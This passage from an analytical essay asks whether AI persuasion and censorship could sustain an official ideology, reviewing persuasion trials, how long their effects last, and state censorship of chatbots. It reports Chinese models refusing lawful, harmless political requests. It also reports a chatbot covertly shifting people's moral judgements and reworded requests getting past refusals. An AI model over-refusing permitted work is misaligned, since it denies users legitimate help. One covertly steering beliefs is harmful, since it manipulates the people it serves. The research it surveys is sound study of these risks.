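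AI's lead over people extends to at least one kind of action, giving to charity. In the fourth of the experiments comparing AI with experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers whose firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

Signing a petition or giving away a few pence is a very small sacrifice. Even so, the gap between belief and action is a problem for a ruler who wants sincere believers. An AI trained to draw people to rallies might succeed without making anyone more convinced, and the ruler would learn as little about belief from the crowds as from the busy committees of the late Soviet Union.

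### Three kinds of tailoring

Much of the fear about AI persuasion comes from the idea that an AI could make a different argument to every citizen. Fitting a message to one person is called tailoring, and an AI can do it in three ways: by using traits known beforehand, such as age or political party, by responding to what the person says during the conversation, or by drawing on a record of that person built over months or years.

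Early studies disagreed about whether AI-written messages persuade people more when tailored to their known traits. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to readers' psychological profiles influenced them more than unmatched ones. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts found no such advantage when GPT-4 fitted political messages to people's demographic traits, and giving the model more traits did not help. They suggested that the best case for a policy might be much the same for everyone. But in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with their critics that one null result could not show that personalised persuasion never works.

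*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) appeared to offer strong evidence for tailoring. In the study, 900 people had short online debates with either GPT-4 or each other. In some debates, the opponent also saw the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 had 81 per cent higher odds than a human opponent of moving people towards its side when it had those details, but no clear advantage without them.

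In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error behind the article's original conclusion that the personal details had made GPT-4 more persuasive. In the corrected comparison, GPT-4 with the details had an advantage of 49 per cent over GPT-4 without them, but the margin of error runs from minus 3 to plus 128 per cent. With 150 debates in each condition, the trial was too small to distinguish a large benefit from none.

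The trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 people, were big enough to detect a small benefit from tailoring. Some of the models saw each participant's first rating and the participant's explanation of it. For others, the researchers also used demographic and political details in training. Tailoring added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. The benefit is therefore probably real, but it is only about a twentieth of the total effect.

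Results from smaller studies are still mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals fitted to the wrong profile did worse in both, so a government with inaccurate files might do better to send everyone the same message. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), an AI debater that relied on personal details did worse than a plain one, but one that combined personal details with statistics did better.

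In the 2025 trials, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points more than a 200-word message written by the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. Part of the difference probably comes from tailoring, since a chatbot can answer the objection someone has just raised. But a conversation also takes longer and contains more information.

The system that selected among a dozen draft replies may also have tailored them, since it took account of the conversation so far. It made open models more persuasive, but it also led them to make more factual claims, so it may simply have selected fuller answers. None of these trials separated the effect of tailoring from that of fuller answers by giving people replies that were equally long and informative but ignored what they had said.

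Even so, tailoring replies to what someone says in the conversation seems more useful than tailoring them to a file on that person, and may help explain why the file adds so little. Someone who opposes a new housing law because they fear their rent will rise will probably say so early on, and the AI can then respond to that fear without having seen their file.

Nobody appears to have tested whether a profile built up over months makes an AI more persuasive about politics or religion. The closest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), had about 2,000 UK adults chat with an AI every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed policies, with the AI arguing in favour, and half discussed personal matters. The AI had summaries of earlier conversations for a random half of all participants.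 These people noticed that it remembered them and saw it as slightly more like a friend, but they found it no more likeable, engaging or helpful than the others did. The trial was mainly about emotional attachment and well-being, and its main findings do not cover whether memory made the AI's political arguments more convincing.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, gave 992 people relationship advice from an AI on five consecutive days. Some had an AI that remembered earlier sessions, some had one with their answers to a long questionnaire, and some had neither. Memory did not make people feel closer to the AI or more willing to accept impossible suggestions in a final test. People whose AI had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but the researchers looked at many outcomes, so this difference could be due to chance.

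*MERIT* (2026), a design for an AI insurance seller, describes what a longer record might contain. The seller keeps a file on each customer from year to year, with summaries of past conversations, an estimate of how persuadable the customer is, and notes on which tactics and concessions have worked. The customers are artificial personas, so the design provides little evidence of how well such a file would work on real people.

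A government file of this kind would be much more informative than a list of traits because it would show which arguments had already moved a particular person. So the weak results for traits do not rule out a larger effect from such a file. But the trials of memory so far give little reason to expect one, and anyone arguing that ideological control could be permanent should not assume it.

### Converting and retaining

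Most participants in these trials were paid volunteers in online research. A government could force citizens to sit through a conversation, but it could not be sure they would pay attention. The trials also did not separately test officials like those whose loss of confidence mattered most in the Soviet bloc. One result suggests that such people might be harder to persuade. In the experiments with expert persuaders, AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

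The opinions tested were also easier to change than belief in an official ideology would be. Most concerned a single policy, and someone could change their mind about it without losing friends or a job. For the first of the 2025 experiments, the researchers chose issues with moderate public support so that opinions had room to change. An official ideology links many beliefs together, and people may have organised their lives around it.

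More importantly, the trials mainly measure how well AI changes people's minds, whereas a regime with an established ideology mostly needs to keep the believers it has. In the imaginary country, nine in ten adults already believe. Someone who rates the creed at 95 out of 100 can raise that rating by only five points, however good the AI's arguments are. The state needs to know whether talking to the AI makes that person less likely to stop believing later.

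The closest evidence we have on believers comes from the petition trials. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on opinion were concentrated among people who had not supported the cause beforehand, and the effects on behaviour among people who had. They checked whether this was because supporters' opinions were already near the top of the scale, and concluded that it did not explain the difference. If the pattern holds for official ideologies, AI could be quite good at getting believers to attend meetings or give money. That would be useful to a regime, but it is not evidence that their belief would last longer.

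A state could instead let some believers lapse and replace them with converts. The imaginary country would have to win over 9 per cent of its unbelievers each year. A larger share changed their minds in the trials against human experts, where 48 per cent of those who had opposed a policy supported it just after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of human persuaders. But most of the effect had faded when researchers asked again months later, and agreeing with one policy is a much smaller change than adopting an ideology.

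To test retention directly, researchers could recruit people who already hold a belief, give a random half of them regular conversations with an AI that defends it, and expose everyone to the same opposing arguments. After a year, they would count how many in each half had stopped believing. If 1 per cent normally lapse each year, as in the imaginary country, the trial would need about 4,700 people in each half to have a good chance of detecting that the AI had halved that rate. That is far fewer people than in the 2025 trials, but researchers would have to follow them for much longer.

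## How long persuasion lasts and what upkeep would take

A state that wants to keep people believing for centuries gains little from AI persuasion that wears off within hours. Premise 3 is therefore that the effects last, or that the state can renew them as fast as they fade. Researchers test how long the effects last by contacting participants again and calculating retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains. If a conversation moves opinion by 10 points and 4 of them remain a month later, retention is 40 per cent.

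### From one week to ten months

The warmth towards political opponents that people gain from talking to a chatbot can mostly fade within a week. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), American Democrats chatted for five minutes with a chatbot playing a typical Republican. Straight afterwards, they rated Republicans 9.75 points more warmly on a scale from 0 to 100 than a control group that had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. A week later the difference was 1.03 points, which could be due to chance. Averages were a poor measure because so many people gave Republicans the lowest ratings. On a measure based on people's rank order, about 21 per cent of the effect remained.

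Two small studies found no fading after two weeks. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to judge scenarios such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot then secretly tried to shift some of these judgements. Among the 47 who came back, arguments for leniency had lowered ratings of immorality by about half a point on a nine-point scale, compared with neutral conversations, and the difference was just as large two weeks later. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing, but ratings after the neutral conversations had fallen too. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people and found that an AI made participants more willing to accept that they might be wrong, which few defenders of an official ideology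 would want to encourage. This effect also lasted 14 days.

In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports an immigration study in which 57 per cent of a chatbot's effect remained after five weeks. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case kept 56 per cent of its effect, so at least in that study, AI persuasion faded at about the same rate as human persuasion.

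*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) found that almost no effects remained after four weeks or more, with one exception. Some of the 1,983 American participants had talked to an AI that posed as a member of their own party and disagreed with them. They still saw their party as further from their own views than did participants whose supposed fellow member had agreed. The gap between the two groups was 5.4 points at first and 3.9 at the follow-up. This is only one result, about American parties, but it should worry a ruler. If it also holds for official ideologies, believers may remember meeting one doubting comrade for longer than they remember a good argument.

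An older experiment suggested that some effects last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed, and reported a reduction in belief that persisted at a two-month follow-up. *Just the Facts* (2026) repeats the experiment with variations and examines a possible weakness. Participants had rated their belief just after setting out their evidence for it, which may have changed the rating. Conspiracy theories may also be a special case, because someone who learns that a factual claim is false can remember the reason. If so, the effect of a good factual refutation of the official creed might last just as long.

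The longest follow-up comes from the experiments that compared AI with human experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate the same policies again, a median of ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which the researchers report as 14 per cent retention. The later figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so retention could be as low as 3 per cent or as high as 26. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers note that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

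Effects on behaviour may not last even that long. About four and a half months after the conversations about Save the Children, participants received another £1 and could again donate any part of it. Neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. A government that only wants a large crowd on a national holiday could hold the conversations the day before. But there is no sign that one conversation makes people willing to make sacrifices when nobody has recently asked them to.

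One conversation is therefore not enough, but fading effects do not always hurt a regime. Most participants in these trials were probably drifting back towards their earlier views, under the influence of the same friends, news and habits. In a country where nine in ten adults already believe the creed, most people would drift back to the creed. A smuggled pamphlet might make a believer doubt for a week and be nearly forgotten by the end of the year. The doubts that matter most to the state are those that daily life keeps renewing, for example through empty shops or a cousin's letters from a richer country.

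### Fast at first, then slowly

Effects in the 2025 trials shrank by roughly 60 per cent in the first month, but the September follow-up found 14 per cent of the original effect left after ten months. Falling from 40 per cent after one month to 14 per cent after ten requires an average loss of only about 11 per cent a month. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month, about 0.01 per cent would have been left.

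Persuasion therefore seems to fade fast at first and then slowly. Perhaps a minority change their minds for good while everyone else drifts back. If so, a state could concentrate its later efforts on the people who had drifted back.

The two figures, however, come from different experiments, which used different AI models, issues and instructions. Neither experiment measured the same people at both one month and ten months. Starting from the 57 per cent in the immigration study would give a different curve. It is also unknown how the effect changes after ten months. If the remaining effect kept shrinking by 11 per cent a month, less than 1 per cent of the original would be left after three years, but if the decline kept slowing, a few per cent might last for decades.

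### What repeated sessions might add

Premise 3 also concerns renewal. Suppose the state gives every adult one session with an AI each month. The first session moves opinion by 10 points. After a month, 4 points of that shift remain, and this remainder then shrinks by 11 per cent a month. The result depends on how repeated sessions combine. The table gives the effect just before the next session, when it is weakest.

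| How sessions combine | After one month (points) | After one year (points) | In the long run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds another 10 points | 4 | 27 | 36 |
| Each brings the effect back up to 10 points, but no higher | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Each adds half as much as the one before | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |

Whether monthly sessions could keep a population loyal depends on how their effects combine. If the effects simply add up, the gain is 36 points, which is more than many people could move because the scale stops at 100. If each session only restores what has faded, the state can hold a modest gain for as long as the sessions continue. But if each session adds half as much as the last, the effect peaks at about 6 points after three months and then fades away, however long the programme lasts.

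No published trial appears to have followed people's political or religious beliefs through months of repeated AI persuasion, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the question to future research, as do Lira Luttges and colleagues. The closest thing to a test is *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), in which Italian adults argued with an AI once a week for four weeks. Each argued about a single topic, such as climate change, and reported after each session how far it had changed their opinion. But the paper mainly describes the data, and the study had no control group that went without these arguments. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four sessions, which also shows how hard it is to keep people coming back.

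Research on news media gives some reason to expect that repeating a message adds less each time. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) describe one earlier study in which a second exposure to partisan news had a smaller effect than the first, and another in which repetition added nothing. In their own experiment, Americans read either one short article about legalising marijuana or two, a week apart. Two articles were not reliably more persuasive than one, but the estimates were extremely imprecise. For Fox News articles, the effect of two could have been anywhere from minus 4.6 to plus 5.9 times the effect of one.

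Baum and colleagues conclude that a big enough experiment would need an unrealistic number of people. That may be too pessimistic for AI. The articles they used had small effects, and the number of participants needed falls with the square of the effect. A conversation three times as persuasive as an article would therefore need only about a ninth as many people. Long series of conversations are also practical. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a study that recruited 1,400 Americans and had most of them talk to an AI 12 times in three weeks, though about personal problems rather than politics.

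Repetition may also affect believers and sceptics differently. In an experiment described by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. With repetition, people who viewed scientific authority favourably found the messages easier to understand and became more likely to support climate action, while the others found them increasingly exhausting and became less likely to support it. If an official creed works the same way, monthly sessions might strengthen the belief of the nine million believers in the imaginary country but push the other million further away. In that case, a state that could tell the two groups apart would do better to excuse the sceptics from the sessions.

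The content of a session may matter as much as its frequency. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compares people who argued for their own political view with people who had to argue for the opposite one. The first group became more sympathetic to the other side immediately after hearing the AI's objections. The second group's gains in understanding seemed to come later and last longer, though the sample was small. A state could use this by asking citizens to defend the official ideology in their own words while the AI raised objections. The risk is that the objections would have to be good, and citizens might never have heard some of them before.

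### The cost in hours

In the experiments against human experts, the typical conversation took 14 minutes. If each of the imaginary country's ten million adults had one such conversation a month, the total would be about 2.3 million hours. Spread evenly over 16 waking hours a day, that is fewer than 5,000 conversations at any one time.

Monthly sessions would take each citizen 2.8 hours a year. If those proved too few, weekly sessions would take about 12 hours and daily ones 85. By comparison, an hour of worship every week takes 52 hours a year, and a two-hour political study meeting every week would take 104. The time required is therefore no obstacle to premise 3, provided that people listen during the sessions.

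A human workforce could supply these hours too. If each propagandist spent 140 hours a month in conversation, monthly sessions for everyone would take about 17,000 propagandists, or one adult in 600. A large ruling party could find that many people, but it would struggle to find 17,000 who argue as well as the best AI and still mean what they say after twenty years. Even Igor, the committed Komsomol organiser, was sick of the league's formalism, and listeners can hear that in a speaker's voice, whereas an AI's delivery would not get worse with repetition.

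### Getting people to listen

To be persuaded, people must first receive a message and then accept it. The trials reported so far mostly measure the second step, because researchers pay people to complete the first. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to account for both. They estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary American campaigning, but that ordinary methods could reach large numbers of voters much more easily. The models they tested are now old, and a more persuasive chatbot would lower the cost, but it would not by itself make more people open the chat.

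Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that research has focused too much on how strongly a message affects each person and too little on how many people it reaches. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce, even with widespread AI. Both arguments fit open societies best. A dictatorship can make attendance compulsory, so its persuasion is limited by how much attention people pay rather than by how many it reaches.

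The trials studied volunteers, so they provide little evidence about people who are forced to take part. Participants in the 2025 trials could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so most were presumably interested. In the later experiments, researchers excluded people who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the task. Even paid volunteers often make little effort, and *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* discarded 27 per cent of the completed responses from its first session after quality checks. People summoned by the state would probably try less hard, and some would resent being there.

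Baum and colleagues provide the best available comparison of willing and unwilling audiences. In their experiments, they assigned people to read or watch partisan news whether or not they would have chosen it. The effects seemed to last longer in people who said they preferred such news to entertainment, although the estimates for these subgroups were imprecise. If that is right, the effects of compulsory sessions would last longest in citizens who would have attended voluntarily.

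A conversation has an advantage over the speeches that late Soviet audiences sat through, because the citizen has to answer. The *Talk2AI* platform required at least 50 words in the first message and instructed the AI never to let the user change the subject. A state could go further and make people repeat a session if their answers were lazy. But citizens would soon learn which answers ended a session fastest, and might share them. The sessions would then produce only outward conformity.

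A state might avoid compulsion by putting its message into AI that people already use. Nyhan and colleagues expect that where a state controls AI development, the technology will carry the regime's preferred account of events. Someone who asks an assistant for help with homework or a tax form has come willingly and is paying attention. But they want help with the task, not a 14-minute political argument, so the political content would have to be brief. The effect of occasional sentences repeated over years is even less certain than the effect of monthly sessions.

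## Shutting out rival sources of information

A state that controls the news has some control over the views that people gradually return to after a persuasive conversation. Premise 4 is that the state can shut out rival sources of information, including the sight of people living well under another system. AI could help such a state, because an approved chatbot can give millions of people the official answer to whatever they ask, but it could also hurt the state if people can use a foreign chatbot that gives a different answer in their own language.

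### Blocking, friction, flooding and steering

Suppose a textile worker wants to know whether people in her trade earn more abroad. The state could block foreign newspapers' websites. It could add friction, so that she can reach those websites only with software that costs a day's pay and often fails. It could flood her search results with hundreds of articles about evictions in foreign cities, so that she gives up before finding any wage figures. Or it could steer the answer she gets from an AI assistant, so that it replies that foreign wages are higher but that rent and medical bills take most of the difference.

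Friction is weaker than blocking but can still work on most people. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by the political scientist Margaret Roberts showing that making information harder to get can deter many people, even if determined ones still get it. The textile worker may be mildly curious about foreign wages, but not enough to spend an evening looking them up.

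When a page is blocked, people can tell that someone is hiding something. If an AI model instead gives them a plausible answer that steers them towards the official view, it satisfies their curiosity and they have no reason to keep looking. States could always steer people through encyclopaedias and textbooks, but an AI model can also answer follow-up questions, such as what rent abroad actually costs.

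### How complete the closure must be

According to research reviewed by Liu and colleagues, Chinese censors concentrate on anything that might help people act together, while even harsh criticism of the government can stay online. Rulers can use criticism to learn which policies are failing and which officials are corrupt. Protest is risky when few people are expected to join, so information that leads citizens to expect a crowd is more dangerous to a regime than a complaint.

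Selective censorship is a sensible policy for a regime that wants to survive, but it may not be enough for one that wants sincere believers. An angry post about a filthy hospital may help a reader conclude that the party has failed, even if it never starts a protest. So although China's rulers have kept power with selective censorship, this is weak evidence that it preserves belief.

The imaginary country of ten million adults shows how much stricter the second goal could be. Suppose that each year one in twenty of its nine million believers would read foreign news if it were freely available, and that one in ten of those readers, or 45,000 people, would lose faith. Friction that put off nine readers in ten would reduce the number to 4,500. But if at least eight in ten adults are to believe after a thousand years, the net loss in the first year can be only about 1,060 believers. Unless the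 country won converts to make up the difference, it would have to put off about 98 per cent of readers.

Those figures leave out the effect of conversation. If each person who stops believing persuades an average of 0.5 others to stop, and they do the same in turn, the total loss doubles. At an average of 0.9, it is ten times as large. Above one, doubt keeps spreading until believers become scarce, however few people read the foreign news at first. A state may therefore be able to tolerate some foreign news getting in if people keep their doubts to themselves, but where doubt spreads easily, even very tight controls will not be enough.

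A system that kept 98 per cent of the public away from foreign news could still fail to keep it from the few thousand people on whom the regime depends. Friction works least well on people who badly want to know something and have the money, skill or foreign languages to find out. In the late Soviet Union, educated city-dwellers were the most critical group, and in 1989 officials' loss of confidence mattered most. Many such people need foreign information for their work.

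The information a state must keep out depends on its official ideology. A party that promises prosperity has to worry about citizens learning of higher wages and better-stocked shops abroad. A church might have more to fear from a historian's account of how its scriptures were written, or from believers meeting kind and contented people who do not share their faith. Such meetings would be hard to prevent with a list of banned topics.

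### How to train a chatbot to censor

AI developers use the word *alignment* for methods that make a model behave as people intend. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue in *Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* that these methods serve whoever decides how the model should behave. The kind of training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from explaining what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

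Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid output that incites people to overturn the socialist system or harms the nation's image. Ball and Hackemann describe three stages at which a developer can enforce such rules.

A developer can remove unwanted text from the data before training a model. Chinese companies reportedly filter out problematic material and keep lists of forbidden keywords, and the party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text that is safe to train on. This is the most thorough method, because a model trained on data that never mentions an event cannot describe it unless someone supplies the facts. It is also the most expensive, because changing the data means retraining the model from scratch.

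After that, the developer can train the model to prefer some answers and refuse certain questions. China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. Such training costs much less than retraining from scratch, but other people can undo it with further training or get around it with carefully worded requests.

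Finally, the company running the chatbot can give it hidden instructions or add a separate filter that blocks forbidden answers. Both are easy to change, so a censor could respond to a scandal the same day. But neither changes the model itself, so anyone who runs their own copy can avoid them.

Ball and Hackemann are surely right that alignment methods can serve censors, because a technique that makes a model follow its developer's rules will work for bad rules as well as good ones. They do not want alignment research to stop, and their remedies include competition between models, better audits and public education. Those remedies suit open societies, but a state with an official ideology could license only one model, audit it for orthodoxy and teach schoolchildren to trust it.

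### What Chinese models refuse

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI models, like China's human censors, treat criticism differently from organisation. They used four American models, four Chinese models, and two smaller models that anyone can download. Earlier research had found that Chinese models refuse politically sensitive requests more often, but they might refuse all kinds of requests more often.

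The comparison between Chinese and American models was inconclusive. The gap in their refusals was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful requests of similar severity. But when the researchers reassigned the country labels in every possible way, about a quarter of the arrangements produced a difference at least that large. Leaving out two of the American models, GPT-4o and Gemini, also made the difference disappear.

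A second experiment was more informative because it compared each model with itself. The researchers wrote 72 lawful, non-violent political requests in the voice of an ordinary citizen. The requests asked for help either in organising other people or only in expressing an opinion, and some supported the government while others opposed it. Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, making 216 in all. The versions differed only in the names of the cities and the word for the government.

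The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. They were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people, and this mattered more than whether the request was for or against the government. They refused to help with some peaceful campaigns that supported the government. The experiment does not show whether Chinese regulation caused this, since the pattern could also have come from the training data or choices the companies made for other reasons.

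A ruler who wanted committed citizens would presumably help them campaign for the government. Refusing makes more sense for a regime that prefers its citizens quiet, whatever they believe. If these models reflect official priorities, they are better suited to keeping order than to producing believers who make sacrifices.

The models also refused some criticism that didn't involve organising, although they could distinguish the two kinds of request when asked to classify them. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because a company risks punishment if its model allows too much, but not if it refuses too much. The state therefore gets cruder censorship than it would choose, and users have a reason to look for another assistant because theirs refuses some harmless tasks.

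When the requests were in Chinese, the models more often deflected them instead of refusing. Deflection is better for a state that cares about what people believe, because a refusal shows that the topic is forbidden, while a smooth change of subject may go unnoticed. Outsiders may also miss it, because researchers can count deleted posts but can't see how a model handled someone else's request.

Refusals slow down someone who is willing to keep rephrasing a question, but they don't make the information impossible to get. In a separate test, an automated program reworded refused requests, making up to 64 attempts at each. The preliminary results indicate that the strictest models were not the hardest to get around.

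### Official text in foreign chatbots

A state can also influence models it does not control. Developers train language models on text from the web, and governments publish a lot of that text for free. In *State media control influences large language models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how Chinese official text affects American models.

Researchers collected about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and 199,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. They compared these with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text. More than 3.1 million of the documents, or 1.64 per cent, shared long passages with the official articles, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share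 ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still take in most of the official text.

Companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that commercial models had seen the same material. They gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of distinctive official phrases. The models each completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases.

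To test the effect of such text, they trained an open model, Llama 2, further on it. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese to questions about China were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news about the same topics had a weaker effect, as did ordinary Chinese web text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China is a democratic country.

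The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers, which had been translated into one language, without knowing the original language of each. They judged the answer to the question in Chinese more favourable to China's government 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent, as expected by chance, for questions that were not about China. When an AI judged the answers, the figure was higher for answers from larger models, reaching 84 per cent for GPT-4o and 88 per cent for Claude Opus.

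These percentages show how often one answer was more favourable, but not by how much. An answer with one kinder adjective counts the same as one that denies a massacre. People who write in Chinese may also view China more favourably than people who write in English, even without censorship. The Llama experiment partly addresses this concern, because scripted articles had more effect than ordinary Chinese text, but nobody outside the companies can repeat it on a commercial model.

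The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries that each contain at least 70 per cent of their language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more models tended to give answers favourable to its government in that country's language. Messing (2026), one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on newer models and 38 countries. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was minus 0.89, where minus 1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

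Governments have an advantage in small languages, because there is less independent text to compete with. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, finds that state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. Someone who can read only Uyghur may therefore get answers fairly close to the official line, even from a foreign chatbot. People who know English can avoid this by asking in English, and companies could give everyone the same option by having the model translate each question into English before answering it.

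Waight and colleagues also expect official text to influence a model more when its phrasing is consistent, because consistent phrasing is easier for the model to pick up. Late Soviet officials used this kind of language, and their audiences grew bored and learned to ignore it. The same repetition would still be effective for training a model, which could then put the doctrine into fresh words for each person who asked.

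The researchers suggest that other large institutions, including religious denominations, could influence models in the same way. A church that has taught the same catechism for centuries phrases its doctrine consistently. But if millions of its critics write in the same language, a model will learn from them too.

### An official AI for the doctrine

China's state news agency, Xinhua, has built an AI called Xinhua Yudian ("Xinhua lexicon") to spread official doctrine openly. Stock exchange filings describe it as an agent for learning, researching and disseminating Xi Jinping Thought. Malay Mail (2026) reported in June that Xinhua's subsidiary Xinhuanet planned to invest more than 1.1 billion yuan (about $162 million, according to The Standard) in the project.

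Xinhua launched the system on 26 June. According to Xinhua's article on the launch, *主动拥抱人工智能时代的积极尝试* (2026), the system draws on several hundred billion characters of text. It sends each user a daily news briefing based on their interests, which the article presents as a change from people having to look for news to having it brought to them. The system also checks documents for incorrect political wording and drafts text in the style of the user's institution.

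The AI current-affairs platform 新华语典 is intended for party and government offices, research institutes, universities and state-owned organisations, according to a report on the project's official approval, *新华语典验收通过 打造权威AI时政资讯智能体标杆* (曹, 2026). One of the experts who reviewed the project warned that AI carries hidden ideological risks, and wanted the platform to teach officials and young people about AI's limits.

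These are the right people to target if officials' confidence matters more than the public's. But much of the system's help is with wording. Xinhua's *新华走笔丨“典悟”新华* (2026), an account by one of the system's developers, describes experienced editors correcting the system's answers on points such as the difference between two near-synonyms for an inspection visit. An official who once had to read a leader's speech closely to write a report on it can now get a draft in seconds. The report will be more orthodox, but the official may have thought less about the doctrine. Late Soviet activists also produced orthodox texts without thinking much about the doctrine.

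The developer writes that several hundred thousand people have used the system. Cowhig (2026) reports in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* that more than 500 million people in China had used AI applications by mid-2026, so fewer than one in 500 of them had tried it. These figures don't measure belief, but they suggest that the political slant of ordinary assistants, which people use for homework or recipes, matters more for the general public than an AI dedicated to doctrine.

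### AI as a leak

A foreign chatbot can also bring in information that a state wants to keep out. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

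This is compatible with the slant Waight and colleagues found. A chatbot can correct a false story about a battle and still describe the president who ordered it in flattering terms. Foreign chatbots therefore threaten a state that relies on specific lies more than one that relies on tone and selective reporting.

A chatbot has a great advantage over a smuggled newspaper because it can respond to each reader's own doubts. A textile worker could ask about her trade, then about rent, and then why her own assistant had given her a different answer. If such answers weaken belief in an official ideology as well as they weakened belief in conspiracy theories, the effect could last for months.

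A state can block foreign chatbots much as it blocks foreign websites, but models with public weights are harder to stop. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model on a private computer without an internet connection. People could share the weights on a memory stick, and no company would have a record of their questions. China requires AI services for the public to pass a security review and register before launch, but that does little to stop someone from running a copied model at home.

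Under the assumptions used earlier, even rare use would matter in the long run. If one in a thousand believers in the imaginary country had such a model, and one in ten of those lost faith each year, that would be 900 people in the first year. This is most of the 1,060 losses the country could withstand, not counting anyone else those people might persuade.

But a downloaded model may itself be censored. Liu and colleagues point out that restrictions built into a model's weights remain in every copy, and they found extra refusals about China even in models with public weights. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chinese laboratories have become leading promoters of such models, so a citizen who downloads a good free model could easily end up with a Chinese one. A skilled user could train away the refusals, but facts that the developer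 removed from the training data would be missing until someone added them back.

Private models also need a fairly powerful computer, and they have no information from after their training, so an old copy can contain facts about a famine ten years ago but not about this year's harvest. A determined state could restrict sales to devices that run only approved software. That would be much more intrusive than blocking a website, and it would have to work even on the engineers who know how to get round it.

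China's government says it takes the threat seriously. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article in the internet regulator's journal that listed six major risks from AI. According to Martin, the first was that AI was directly threatening the country's political, institutional and ideological security. Chen wrote that hostile forces were using it to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in large quantities. Cowhig summarises the warning more bluntly, and says it includes a threat to the Communist Party's governing position.

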